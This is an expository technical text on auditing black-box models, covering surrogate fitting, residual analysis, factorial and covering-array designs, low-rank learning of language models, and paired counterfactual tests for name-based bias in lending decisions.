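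Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained four kinds of model to predict how patients would fare after a stroke, planted a fault in most of the copies they tested, and measured how well surrogates fitted them. An analyst's surrogate with 42 terms, nearly all of them additive, explained 96% of the variance in the models' log-odds on average. It did best on logistic regressions (99%), which are almost additive themselves, and worst on neural networks (about 93%). Surrogates written by a language model fitted somewhat better, but typically had 128 terms. The analyst's surrogate was off by 0.19 log-odds on average, enough to turn a 20% risk into 23%.

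To validate the surrogate, the lender's tester sends the vendor's model 500 applications that were not used in the fit. For each one, the tester calculates the residual, which is the log-odds of the vendor's score minus the surrogate's prediction. Patterns in the residuals show what the surrogate fails to capture.

Suppose the vendor's model doubles the odds of default for everyone with a debt ratio above 0.45. If the lender has always refused such applicants, neither a back-test nor the rule about rising debt would detect this. Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds, so the score jumps by that amount at 0.45. A smooth spline can't fit a jump, so the residuals will be negative just below 0.45 and positive just above it. If the tester adds a step at 0.45 to the surrogate, the pattern disappears and the fitted step measures the jump. This doesn't show the jump is a mistake, but the tester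 can ask the vendor to justify it.

An interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another, leaves a different pattern. Suppose each 0.1 increase in the debt ratio raises the log-odds by 0.5 for most applicants but lowers them by 0.2 for the 10% whose credit file is less than a year old. An additive surrogate fits one debt curve for everyone. If the two groups have similar debt ratios, the fitted slope will be the weighted average, 0.43. For each 0.1 increase in the debt ratio, the residuals will fall by 0.63 for applicants with young files and rise by 0.07 for the others. In a plot of all applicants together, the two trends cancel out. The tester therefore has to plot the residuals against one input separately for different values of another, and six inputs make 15 pairs to check.

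The average residual in a group can be much smaller than the interaction that produces it. Suppose the model adds 0.8 to the log-odds of self-employed applicants with high debt ratios, half of the applicants are self-employed, and half of each employment group have high debt ratios. The surrogate will absorb much of the shift by raising its separate contributions for self-employment and debt, leaving an average residual of only 0.2 in the affected group. Liu and Yang had planned to measure such shifts by average residuals, but changed their method before the experiment because of this problem. They added a term to the surrogate that equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, then refitted the surrogate. In the lender's example, the coefficient of that term would be 0.8.

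The 500 new applications are no longer an independent test once the tester has used them to improve the surrogate. The final version must be tested on another new batch, which brings the lender's total to 7,000 of its 10,000 queries.

### How a fault can hide behind a good fit

The usual summary of a surrogate's accuracy is R-squared, the share of the variance in the output that the surrogate explains:

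*R*² = 1 − (mean squared residual) / (variance of *y*)

Suppose the log-odds from the vendor's model have a variance of 4, and a fault shifts them by 2 units on 1% of inputs. A surrogate that reproduces everything except the fault has a mean squared residual of 0.01 × 2² = 0.04 and an R-squared of 1 − 0.04/4 = 0.99.

A surrogate whose log-odds are off by 0.2 for every applicant has the same R-squared as one that is off by 2 for one applicant in a hundred and exact for the rest. An error of 0.2 can change a predicted risk of 5% to about 6%, which the lender could probably tolerate. An error of 2 can change it to 28% or 0.7%. Least-squares fitting may leave these rare large errors uncorrected because they add little to the total squared error.

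The tester should therefore look at the largest residuals individually. The fault would affect about 5 of the 500 new applications, each with a residual near 2. If all of these came from, say, farmers with two or more recent credit applications, the tester could send more applications of that kind to confirm the pattern. Residuals cannot reveal a fault that affects only combinations of inputs the tester never sends.

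Some rare faults appear in the surrogate itself. In one of Liu and Yang's models, unconsciousness wrongly lowered the predicted risk of death or dependency. This fault affected only 1% of patients but changed their log-odds by 3.85 on average. In a model with a variance of 4, a surrogate that ignored it would still have an R-squared of about 0.96, as high as the average for the analyst's surrogates. But an additive surrogate can represent the fault because it involves a single input, and any doctor who saw a negative coefficient for unconsciousness would suspect a fault.

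### Models whose output depends on earlier inputs

The lender's score has no memory: it treats each application the same way whatever came before. Control engineers more often deal with systems that do have memory, such as a tank whose water level depends on how much water has already flowed in. Schoukens and Ljung describe several ways to model them. One makes the output a function of the last few inputs, and another adds the last few outputs. The most general gives the model an internal state *x*, which each input *u* updates:

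*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)) and *y*(*t*) = *h*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*))

A chat session with a language model has memory in this sense, because a reply depends on the earlier messages. Many products resend the whole conversation with each new message, so the tester can treat the conversation as one long input to a model without memory. If the vendor stores notes about the user between sessions, however, the tester can't see part of the state. The tester can open a new account for each test to start from a clean state, but then the tests won't show how the product behaves for a customer who has used it for months.

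When a system has memory, what a test reveals depends partly on the order of the inputs. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard condition on the input sequence, called persistent excitation. To check it, the engineer writes the sequence in a row with shifted copies beneath it and confirms that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The constant sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 fails even with two rows, since both are (1, 1, 1). The sequence 1, 0, 0, 1 gives the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and passes. For linear systems, one sufficiently long recording with persistent excitation is enough to determine whether any shorter sequence of inputs and outputs could have come from the same system. Language models are not linear, so a tester has no such guarantee. But the order of inputs still matters, and a thousand single-message prompts don't show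 how the model behaves in the twentieth message of a conversation.

Validation also becomes harder. Schoukens and Ljung report that one model of two connected water tanks predicted the next water level with an error of 0.057% when given the true previous levels. When it had only the inputs and its own earlier predictions, the error was 4.62%, about 80 times as large. A surrogate that predicts a chatbot's next reply from a real transcript may likewise fail to reproduce an entire conversation.

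### Why the method recovers behaviour but not reasons

Different internal workings can produce identical outputs. Suppose one model multiplies the debt ratio by 5 and adds the result to the log-odds, while another multiplies it by 10 and adds half the result. Their scores are the same for every applicant, so no number of queries can distinguish them. Engineers call this an identifiability problem. A quantity is identifiable only if different values would lead to different outputs. Sivaranjani and colleagues describe a school of control theory that avoids the problem by defining a system as the set of all input and output sequences it can produce, without reference to its internal workings.

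A lack of excitation, meaning inputs too limited to tell candidate models apart, can look similar, but the tester can fix it. If two candidate surrogates agree on all 6,000 recorded applications but differ for applicants with short credit histories and high debt ratios, a few queries about such applicants will show which is right.

For the lender, this limit matters most when the surrogate reveals something suspicious. Suppose applicants from one district receive an extra 0.4 in log-odds. The vendor's model may have learned this from a real excess of defaults there, or from a few unlucky loans in a small sample. The scores would be the same in both cases, so the lender would need the training data or new repayment records to distinguish them. Even a surrogate with an R-squared of 1, which reproduces the score exactly, could describe borrowers poorly. Liu and Yang note that in medicine, too,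 an accurate description of a model will include any noise the model has learned.

### Copying a model and explaining single decisions

Model copying, or extraction, also involves fitting a model to a black box's answers, but the aim is to replace the original with a model that gives the same outputs. *Cracking black-box models* describes attackers who train such copies to find inputs that will fool the original. A copy doesn't have to be readable. A large neural network trained on the vendor's scores might match them better than an additive surrogate without helping the lender understand how the score works. Queries for fitting a surrogate look much like queries for copying to the vendor, so a buyer should check that its contract allows them.

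Methods for explaining single decisions have a narrower aim. LIME, a widely used one, fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs for inputs close to one case. For an applicant with an eight-month-old credit file, it might correctly show that more debt lowers the predicted risk. It would not show that more debt raises the predicted risk for most other applicants, or how many people the unusual pattern affects. A surrogate for the whole operating distribution can show both, but may be less accurate for any one applicant.

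### Language models and low logit rank

An additive surrogate needs a short list of inputs, but a language model's input is text of any length. Two papers from late 2025 suggest that language models nevertheless have a structure simple enough to identify, at least in theory.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged the log-probabilities of open models such as OLMo in a large table. Each row stands for an opening text, and each column for a continuation followed by one possible next token. Each entry is the log-probability of that token after the opening and continuation, minus the average log-probability over all possible next tokens. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which every other row can be built as a weighted sum. If the rank is *d*, then *d* numbers can summarise everything about an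 opening that affects what follows.

The tables, which had up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, were close to low-rank. The researchers also proved that a language model with a rank of exactly *d* is equivalent to a simple system whose memory is a list of *d* numbers. Each new token updates the list by a linear rule that depends on the token and its position.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), published in December, contains the result of most interest to testers. It gives an algorithm that can learn any language model of approximately low rank from queries, with a proof that the number of queries grows only polynomially. The algorithm works much like the lender's procedure. It keeps a set of basic openings and a set of test continuations, and expresses other openings as weighted sums of the basic ones. It then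 checks the predicted log-probabilities against the real model on newly sampled text. When a check fails, the algorithm adds the continuation that exposed the error to its set and starts again. A table of rank *d* allows only about *d* such failures at each position in the text.

The proof assumes that each query returns the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. Golowich and colleagues write that many APIs support such queries, but no endpoint in the OpenRouter count returned more than 20 log-probabilities per token. Sampled text alone is not enough in general, because even rank-2 models can encode a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve from samples.

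The bound on the number of queries is also too large to be practical. It grows as *T*¹³*d*⁴|Σ|⁴/ε⁴ for texts of *T* tokens, a rank of *d*, a vocabulary of |Σ| tokens and an allowed error of ε. With 100 tokens of text, a rank of 100, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.1, it is about 10⁵⁸ queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is a worst case, and a simplified version of the algorithm did learn to write simple, slightly garbled children's stories from a very small model.

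Real models also don't fit the theorem's assumptions well. The theorem assumes that the error of the low-rank approximation shrinks faster than 1/*d*^9.5 as the rank *d* grows. In the researchers' own measurements on a version of OLMo, the error shrank at about 1/*d*^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times as high.

Even if a buyer could run the algorithm, the guarantee would leave out much of what the buyer wants to know. It limits the total variation distance between the copy and the original, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. A copy within 0.01 of the original could entirely lack a behaviour that occurs in 1% of texts, much as a surrogate with an R-squared of 0.99 can miss a fault. The distance is also measured over texts that the model would write by itself, not over the loan files that the lender would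 send it. If a phrase that the model would almost never write triggers a fault, the copy could be completely wrong about the fault and still satisfy the guarantee. The copy also does not explain the model's behaviour, since it consists of long lists of openings, continuations and log-probabilities.

A buyer can still fit a surrogate to one narrow behaviour of a language model. Suppose the lender rents a model to summarise loan files and worries that the summaries leave out missed payments. The tester can write files that vary in length, in the number of missed payments and in where those payments appear, and record whether each summary mentions them. An additive surrogate for the log-odds of a mention then has only three inputs. Each result is a yes or no, so the tester would fit the surrogate by logistic regression instead of least squares. The tester would also need many summaries, because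 a single yes or no gives little information and may change when the model summarises the same file again. The surrogate might show that the model tends to leave out missed payments in the middle of long files, but it would apply only to files like those the tester wrote.

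## Designed sweeps of the inputs

Most of the lender's queries so far have used past applications, where the most informative combinations of inputs may be rare. The tester can use the remaining 3,000 of the 10,000 queries on invented applicants. Statisticians call the choice of such inputs the design of an experiment. An input the tester varies on purpose is a factor, and the values it takes are its levels.

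### Why changing one input at a time fails

A sweep that starts from a typical applicant and changes one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for an applicant with a low debt ratio and few recent credit applications. Raising either input alone leaves the prediction at 10%, so neither seems to matter, but raising both increases it to 30%.

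A factorial design includes every combination of the chosen levels, which here takes four queries. Write *y*₊₋ for the output when the debt ratio is high and recent applications are low, and so on. The main effect of the debt ratio is the average output at its high level minus the average at its low level:

main effect = (*y*₊₋ + *y*₊₊)/2 − (*y*₋₋ + *y*₋₊)/2 = (10 + 30)/2 − (10 + 10)/2 = 10 points

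Recent applications also have a main effect of 10 points. The interaction is half the difference between the effect of debt when recent applications are high and its effect when they are low:

interaction = [(*y*₊₊ − *y*₋₊) − (*y*₊₋ − *y*₋₋)]/2 = (20 − 0)/2 = 10 points

With *N* queries and two levels per factor, one formula gives all of these effects:

effect = (2/*N*) Σ *zᵢyᵢ*

For a main effect, *zᵢ* is +1 where the factor is high and −1 where it is low. For an interaction, *zᵢ* is the product of the factors' ±1 values. A main effect can mislead when the interaction is large. In this example, raising the debt ratio adds either 0 or 20 points, but the main effect is the average, 10.

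Interactions also depend on the scale. If each factor doubled the odds of default, the four risks would be 10%, 18.2%, 18.2% and 30.8%. The interaction would be 2.2 percentage points on the probability scale but zero in log-odds. The tester should therefore calculate effects on the same scale as the surrogate. The original pattern of 10%, 10%, 10% and 30% contains an interaction on either scale.

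Real models can also pass with each change alone but fail when two are combined. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied four fairly small models that answer questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in 20 ways, such as blurring it, altered the typed question in another 20 ways, and tried all 400 pairs of alterations. For the two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed under all 40 single changes failed under at least one pair. In one case, the model still answered "Black" after either a slight blur or a few misread characters, but answered "Brown" after both.

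Each question went through 400 paired tests, and fewer than 0.6% of these tests failed. Random variation can't explain most of the failures, because about 90% recurred when the researchers reran them, whereas only 0.3–0.6% of comparable passing tests changed to failures.

### Fractional factorials and aliasing

If the lender tests two levels of each of the six inputs, a full factorial design takes 2⁶ = 64 queries, which is easy to run. Each added two-level factor doubles that number, so 20 yes-or-no features of a prompt have over a million combinations. A fractional factorial design uses a carefully chosen subset of the combinations.

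NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains the cost with three factors and four runs. The trick is to set the third factor to the product of the other two. For the lender, the four applicants might be:

| Debt ratio (*x*₁) | Recent applications (*x*₂) | Self-employed (*x*₃ = *x*₁*x*₂) | Predicted risk |
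|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 10% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 10% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 10% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 30% |

Suppose the model doesn't use employment type and behaves as before. The two self-employed applicants average 20% and the other two average 10%, so the tester would wrongly conclude that self-employment adds 10 points. The whole difference comes from the interaction between debt and recent applications. That interaction has the same column of plus and minus signs as the effect of employment type, so the tester can't separate them. Statisticians call this aliasing. In this design, every main effect is aliased with the interaction of the other two factors, and the tester has to assume that those interactions are small.

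The tester can remove the ambiguity by running the other half of the design, in which *x*₃ = −*x*₁*x*₂. The apparent effect of self-employment then becomes −10 points. Averaging the apparent effects from the two halves gives the true main effect, zero, and half their difference gives the interaction, 10 points. NIST describes the same remedy for a four-factor design, where eight more runs complete the full set of 16.

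Aliasing is less of a problem with more factors. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes ENACT, an experiment that tested six changes to feedback reports for health-care staff using 32 of the 64 possible combinations. Main effects and two-way interactions were aliased only with higher-order interactions, which are usually small, but three-way interactions were aliased with one another.

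In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to the training of a small language model, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. An attention gate, one of the five, lowered the model's prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the plain model, but raised it by 0.002 on average across the 16 combinations. Testing one change at a time can therefore also show a benefit that mostly disappears when other changes are present.

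Sengupta ran every combination twice and got very similar effects both times. This agreement shows that random variation was small, but it doesn't reduce the aliasing, because both runs mix the same effects. A measured effect near zero could even be the sum of two large effects that cancel out.

### Covering arrays

If the tester only wants to know whether any combination of inputs causes a failure, a covering array takes fewer tests than a factorial design. A factorial design balances how often each combination appears so that the tester can estimate effects, while a covering array only has to include each combination at least once. The array's strength is the number of inputs whose combinations it covers, so an array of strength 2 contains every pair of values for every two inputs. NIST gives an example in which five tests cover all pairs of values for four yes-or-no inputs.

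Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, but six tests are enough to try every pair of inputs in all four combinations of "yes" and "no". In the first test, every input is "no". Across the other five, each input is "yes" in a different set of three tests. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so each of the ten inputs gets its own set. Any two sets overlap, so both inputs are "yes" together at least once. The sets also differ, so each input is "yes" at least once while the other is "no". The first test covers the case where both are "no".

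Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, give the general rule. For *k* yes-or-no inputs, the minimum is the smallest *N* that satisfies

*k* ≤ C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉)

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Covering combinations of three inputs takes more tests, but not many more: LogiGear Magazine prints an array that does it for ten inputs with 13.

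Each test in a covering array passes or fails, so the tester needs an oracle to decide which. The lender could use its rule that more debt never lowers the predicted risk, and checking it takes two queries per test. If a test fails, the tester still has to find out which inputs caused the failure.

The method also assumes that a few inputs are enough to trigger a failure. Hiess and Kampel cite analyses of failure reports in which most software failures involved at most four to six inputs. A pairwise array may miss failures that depend on more than two inputs. For example, three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations, so six tests must miss at least two. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that in deep learning, these methods provide coverage without modelling how interactions between inputs affect the output.

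Wan and Wang's results suggest that pairwise coverage is a weak test of machine-learning models. Their arrays had four factors: the kind and strength of the photo damage, and the kind and strength of the text damage. The 25 tests in an array found only 53–57% of the questions that had passed each change alone but failed some pair of changes. Using the 25 tests to try the strongest damage of every kind found 65–68%. Many failures apparently depended on three or four factors, such as a particular strength of blur with a particular strength of misreading.

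### Space-filling designs

A two-level design can't show a curve or locate a jump. If the tester tries only debt ratios of 0.2 and 0.6, a jump at 0.45 looks the same as a steady rise. More levels help, but testing every combination of four numerical inputs at four levels each takes 4⁴ = 256 queries and still covers only four debt ratios.

A Latin hypercube uses the same 256 queries to try 256 different debt ratios. The tester divides the range of every input into 256 equal slices and arranges the points so that each slice of each input contains exactly one. Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, give the formula for inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1:

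*xᵢⱼ* = (*lᵢⱼ* − *uᵢⱼ*)/*n*

Here *lᵢⱼ* is the slice number for input *j* in query *i*, *uᵢⱼ* is a random number between 0 and 1, and *n* is the number of queries. Each input's slice numbers are 1 to *n* in shuffled order.

Shuffling spreads out each input separately, but it may leave gaps in the combinations of two inputs. In Deng and colleagues' example with seven points, the slice numbers for two of the inputs are (4, 6), (1, 2), (5, 5), (7, 7), (2, 4), (6, 1) and (3, 3). Six of the points lie near the diagonal, and only (6, 1) combines a high value of one input with a low value of the other. A maximin design avoids such clusters by making the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible.

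Another measure of quality is the fill distance, which is the distance from the emptiest spot in the input region to its nearest query:

*h* = maxₓ minⱼ ‖*x* − *xⱼ*‖

Deng and colleagues cite a theorem that, for a common type of surrogate called a Gaussian process, the largest possible error shrinks to zero as the fill distance *h* does. The theorem applies only to smooth functions, so it doesn't cover a model whose output jumps. Halving *h* also takes roughly 2⁴ = 16 times as many queries with four inputs, and 64 times as many with six. Space-filling designs therefore suit a tester who wants an overall picture of a fairly smooth model with few inputs, and who doesn't yet know what kind of surrogate will fit.

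### D-optimal designs

If the tester already knows the form of the surrogate, some queries are much more informative than others. Suppose the tester uses ten queries, with inputs between 0 and 1, to fit a straight line to noisy outputs. The variance of the fitted slope is σ²/Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)², where σ² is the variance of the noise. Evenly spaced queries make the sum 1.02. Placing five queries at each end instead raises it to 2.5, which cuts the variance of the slope by nearly 60%.

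A D-optimal design extends this to any number of coefficients. It maximises det(*X*ᵀ*X*), where *X* has one row for each query and one column for each coefficient, which minimises the volume of the region in which the true coefficients plausibly lie. However, the design is optimal only if the assumed form is correct. Ten queries at the two ends of an input's range measure a straight line very well, but they can't reveal a bend in the middle.

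Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, avoid this problem by assuming a straight line only over short distances. Their method runs a small full two-level factorial design around a real case, querying the model at the corners of a cube, and calculates the slope for each input. It then averages the slopes for the debt ratio over applicants with similar debt ratios, and adds up these averages from the lowest ratio to the highest to draw a curve. In simulations, the method was more accurate than older ones, particularly when the inputs were strongly correlated.

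With *p* inputs, the cube has 2*ᵖ* corners. Testing the lender's four numerical inputs would take 16 queries per applicant, so its remaining 3,000 queries would cover only 187 applicants. The method also assumes that the model is nearly linear inside each cube, so a jump there would appear as a steep slope.

### Sensitivity indices

A Sobol index measures how much of the variation in the output comes from a given input. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, describe engineers using this kind of analysis to pick out the dominant inputs before looking at particular cases. For input *xᵢ*, the first-order index is

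*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*y* | *xᵢ*]) / Var(*y*)

The numerator is the variance of the average output at each value of *xᵢ*. In the example with risks of 10%, 10%, 10% and 30%, the variance of the output is 75 if the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The average risk is 10% at low debt and 20% at high debt, and the variance of those two averages is 25. The debt ratio's index is therefore 25/75, or one third. Recent applications account for another third, and the interaction for the remaining third. The total index, which includes an input's interactions, is two thirds for each input.

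These shares depend on the operating distribution. If only 10% of applicants had high debt and, independently, 10% had many recent applications, each input alone would account for 9% of the variance and the interaction for 82%. The calculation assumes that the inputs vary independently. If they are correlated, their shares overlap.

A standard way to estimate the first-order and total indices takes *N*(*d* + 2) queries for *d* inputs, or 8,000 for the lender with *N* = 1,000. The tester could calculate the indices from the surrogate without new queries. But an additive surrogate has no interactions, so it would put their share at zero even if the vendor's model has them.

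### Impossible combinations

Designs that combine inputs freely can include impossible applicants, such as an unemployed person with a salary of 120,000. They can also include applicants who are possible but extremely rare, such as someone with a week-old credit file and a debt ratio of 0.8. Such combinations are common in these designs when the inputs are correlated. For example, if high earners nearly always have old credit files, almost no real applicants match the corner of a factorial design with high income and a new file.

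Queries that describe impossible applicants can distort the results. In the example with one risk of 30%, all three effects come from the applicant who is high on both factors. If no such applicant can exist, the model returns 10% for every real applicant, and the main effects of 10 points are irrelevant. The model probably had no similar training examples, so its output for that applicant is an extrapolation. A tester might still send a few impossible applications to see how the model handles typing errors or fraud, but should analyse them separately.

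For covering arrays, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines the goal under such constraints as including each valid combination in at least one valid test. Deleting the invalid tests from a finished array can miss this goal. Each test in the six-test array covers 45 pairs of values, one for each pair of inputs, so deleting a test because of one impossible pair may lose valid pairs that appear in no other test. The tester should instead state the constraints before building the array, as NIST's IPOG algorithm allows.

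When it is unclear which combinations of inputs are possible, the tester can stay close to real applicants. Chang and Chang compare two ways of drawing the curve for one input. A partial dependence plot sets every applicant's debt ratio to each value in turn, whatever their other inputs, and so produces many unrealistic applicants. Accumulated local effects (ALE) use only applicants whose debt ratio is already close to each value, and change that ratio slightly. Chang and Chang's own method does the same with its small cubes. This keeps the queries realistic, but the tester learns little about combinations that are absent from past applications and might appear next year.

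### Repeat queries and adaptive designs

A conventional credit score needs few repeat queries, but with a language model the tester needs enough queries to separate the effects from random variation. In a balanced two-level design with *N* queries, the standard error of every effect is

SE = 2σ/√*N*

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. For a yes-or-no result that occurs about half the time, σ is 0.5, and a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 2,500 queries. The number of factors doesn't appear in the formula. A suitable design can therefore measure ten main effects with the same 2,500 queries, if the interactions aliased with them are negligible. Changing ten factors one at a time would take 1,250 queries for the baseline and another 1,250 for each factor, or 13,750 in all.

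If the lender is testing a model that summarises loan files, most of these queries should use different files, so that the result applies to more than a few of them. But the tester also needs some exact repeats to measure the randomness. Sengupta first estimated the noise without repeats, from the spread of the 15 measured effects, assuming that most were really zero. Many of the effects were real, so this estimate was about six times too high. Only three effects stood out from the noise under that estimate, compared with ten after the repeats.

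*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) repeats random simulations of a lending system until 1.96*s*/(*m̄*√*n*) is below 0.05, where *m̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the *n* results so far. This puts the estimated mean within about 5% of the true mean with 95% confidence. The rule requires about 170 runs for an event with a probability of 0.9, but nearly 14,000 for one with a probability of 0.1. A tester studying rare failures would do better to set an absolute margin of error.

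An adaptive design uses early results to choose later queries. The simplest kind has two stages. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used a 16-run half-fraction of five factors only to find main effects, then studied interactions in a follow-up with fewer factors. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) describes a prompt experiment on a DeepSeek model with a statistical test after every batch of queries. Repeating an ordinary significance test after each batch and stopping at the first positive result would give too many false alarms, so the experiment used e-values, a measure of evidence that allows for repeated checking.

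Results from other models can also help testers choose which combinations to test. Wan and Wang ranked combinations of damage by how often they had caused failures in other models. The first 25 combinations in this order found about 80% of the affected questions, compared with 53–57% for the covering arrays. However, such rankings favour familiar weaknesses, and a new model may have different ones. Methods that search for the worst possible input focus even more on failures, so they don't give a balanced picture of the model.

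### Prompt features as factors

A buyer of a language model can treat the parts of a prompt as factors. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, screened 15 short instructions, such as "Think through this step by step", to see which helped Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems. They put exactly three instructions in every prompt because long lists can confuse a model. For each design, they tested 21 of the 455 possible prompts, always on the same 200 problems.

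Each prompt was limited to three instructions, which rules out ordinary fractional factorials, so the researchers wrote an algorithm to balance how often each instruction appeared and how often each pair appeared together. Exact balance was impossible because 15 instructions form 105 pairs and the 21 prompts contain only 63, so at least 42 pairs never appeared. The analysis therefore had to assume that instructions don't interact much. The effects are also relative, since adding one instruction always meant leaving out another.

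Xie and colleagues compared nine designs, including three tuned with a small pilot experiment. In all three tuned designs, two instructions clearly lowered accuracy: one to define variables and set up equations, and one to organise the information in a table. They then combined the three instructions that looked worst in each design and tested them on new problems. For eight of the nine designs, accuracy fell by 4 to 7 percentage points from a baseline of about 83%. The exception was the tuned design with the best fit to its own 21 results, with an R-squared of 0.91.

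Improvements were much harder to confirm. The best prompt made of apparently helpful instructions gained 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. A randomly chosen set of 21 prompts led to a gain of 1.1 points, as much as one of the tuned designs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small screen can find harmful instructions, but weak evidence that it can find helpful ones, at least for a model that already answers most of the problems correctly.

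Full factorial designs are practical when only a few prompt features vary. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, varied three features: whether the treatment was standard or alternative, whether the user spoke of it positively or negatively, and whether the five questions were asked in one conversation or separately. They analysed 1,272 conversations with 14 models, now superseded, and had another language model grade the answers for safety.

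Crossing the factors was necessary because the effect of positive wording depended on the type of treatment. For alternative treatments, 15.4% of conversations were unsafe when the user was positive and 1.6% when the user was negative. For standard treatments, the rates were 8.7% and 13.4%. Positive wording therefore raised the unsafe rate by 13.9 points for alternative treatments and lowered it by 4.7 points for standard ones. A tester who had asked only about standard treatments would have concluded that positive wording was safer. The main effect of positive wording is only 4.6 points, while its interaction with treatment type is 9.3 points. That interaction is another form of the study's main finding, that models gave unsafe answers in 14.4% of conversations when the user's view went against the medical evidence and in 5.1% when it agreed.

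Which conversation format shows the larger effect can depend on the scale used to measure it. Going against the evidence raised the unsafe rate from 8.2% to 21.2% when questions were asked separately, and from 2.2% to 8.1% when they were asked in one conversation. In percentage points, the increase was more than twice as large for separate questions, but the odds rose about threefold for separate questions and fourfold in one conversation. Kouzy and colleagues tested the interaction on the odds scale and found no significant difference between the formats.

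The study sent each prompt only once, so it can't separate a model's random variation from its response to a particular treatment. The grading was also imperfect, since the grader's overall rating matched the human one in 73% of conversations in a pilot. The averages are a poor guide to any single product, because unsafe rates ranged from 0.8% to 36.8% across the models. A buyer could repeat the design on its own model with 30 treatments, two wordings and two formats, which makes 120 conversations and 600 queries. But several of the best models gave just one unsafe result in about 120 conversations, and a buyer with such a model would need many more conversations to learn which factor mattered.

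## Counterfactual probes

A designed sweep shows which inputs matter to a model. If the tester hopes that a particular input doesn't matter, a counterfactual probe can check this with two queries that differ only in that input. A lender, for example, might check that changing only an applicant's sex or religion doesn't change the loan decision. The probe tests a metamorphic relation in which the output should stay the same.

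Write the model as *f*(*a*, *x*), where *a* is the attribute and *x* is everything else in the input. For two values *a*₁ and *a*₀, the effect on one applicant is

*d*(*x*) = *f*(*a*₁, *x*) − *f*(*a*₀, *x*)

The tester averages *d*(*x*) over applicants from the operating distribution. For example, the lender could take 500 past applications that the vendor's model has scored, switch only the employment type between salaried and self-employed, and send them again. If the self-employed versions score 0.3 higher in log-odds on average, that is how much the model adds for self-employment. The tester should also check the individual differences, because effects of +0.3 for half the applicants and −0.3 for the other half average to zero.

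The probe measures how the attribute affects the model's output. It doesn't measure how self-employment affects people's finances, or whether self-employed borrowers default more often. It also works only for attributes that the model receives. The lender's score has no input for sex or race, so neither can affect it directly. But a language model that reads whole loan files and recommends approval or refusal also receives each applicant's name, which often suggests the person's sex, ethnicity or religion.

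### From résumés to language models

The design comes from studies of human employers. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004). Most adverts received two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, one résumé chosen at random got a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other got a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of work experience.

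Bertrand and Mullainathan couldn't send an employer the same résumé twice under different names without giving the experiment away, so they relied on random assignment to make the two sets of résumés alike on average. If a model keeps no memory between queries, a tester can do better by sending the same résumé twice and changing only the name, so that no other difference between résumés can affect the comparison.

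### A paired test

Suppose the lender sends each of 1,000 loan files to its rented language model twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The model makes the same decision on both versions in 958 pairs, approves only the A version in 30, and approves only the B version in 12. The net gap is (30 − 12)/1,000, or 1.8 percentage points in favour of group A.

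McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the 42 pairs in which the decisions differ. If the model had no preference for either group, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 18² / 42 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests, and a value of 7.7 or more in about 0.6%. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, to correct for small counts. That lowers the statistic to 6.9 and raises the probability to about 0.9%. Either way, the lender has good evidence that the model favours the names from group A.

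The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.1 points. McNemar's statistic doesn't measure this size, because it ignores pairs whose two outcomes agree. If the same 30 and 12 flips had come from 100,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 7.7, but the gap would be only 0.018 points.

The test also doesn't show which decisions were wrong. If names shouldn't matter, at least one decision in each of the 42 pairs is a mistake, but the model may have been too strict with one version or too lenient with the other. It also doesn't show why 12 pairs favored group B. Random variation could explain them, or the model could prefer group B in certain kinds of file. The tester should read all 42 files. If most of the other 30 came from owners of small businesses, for example, the lender would have found a failure mode.

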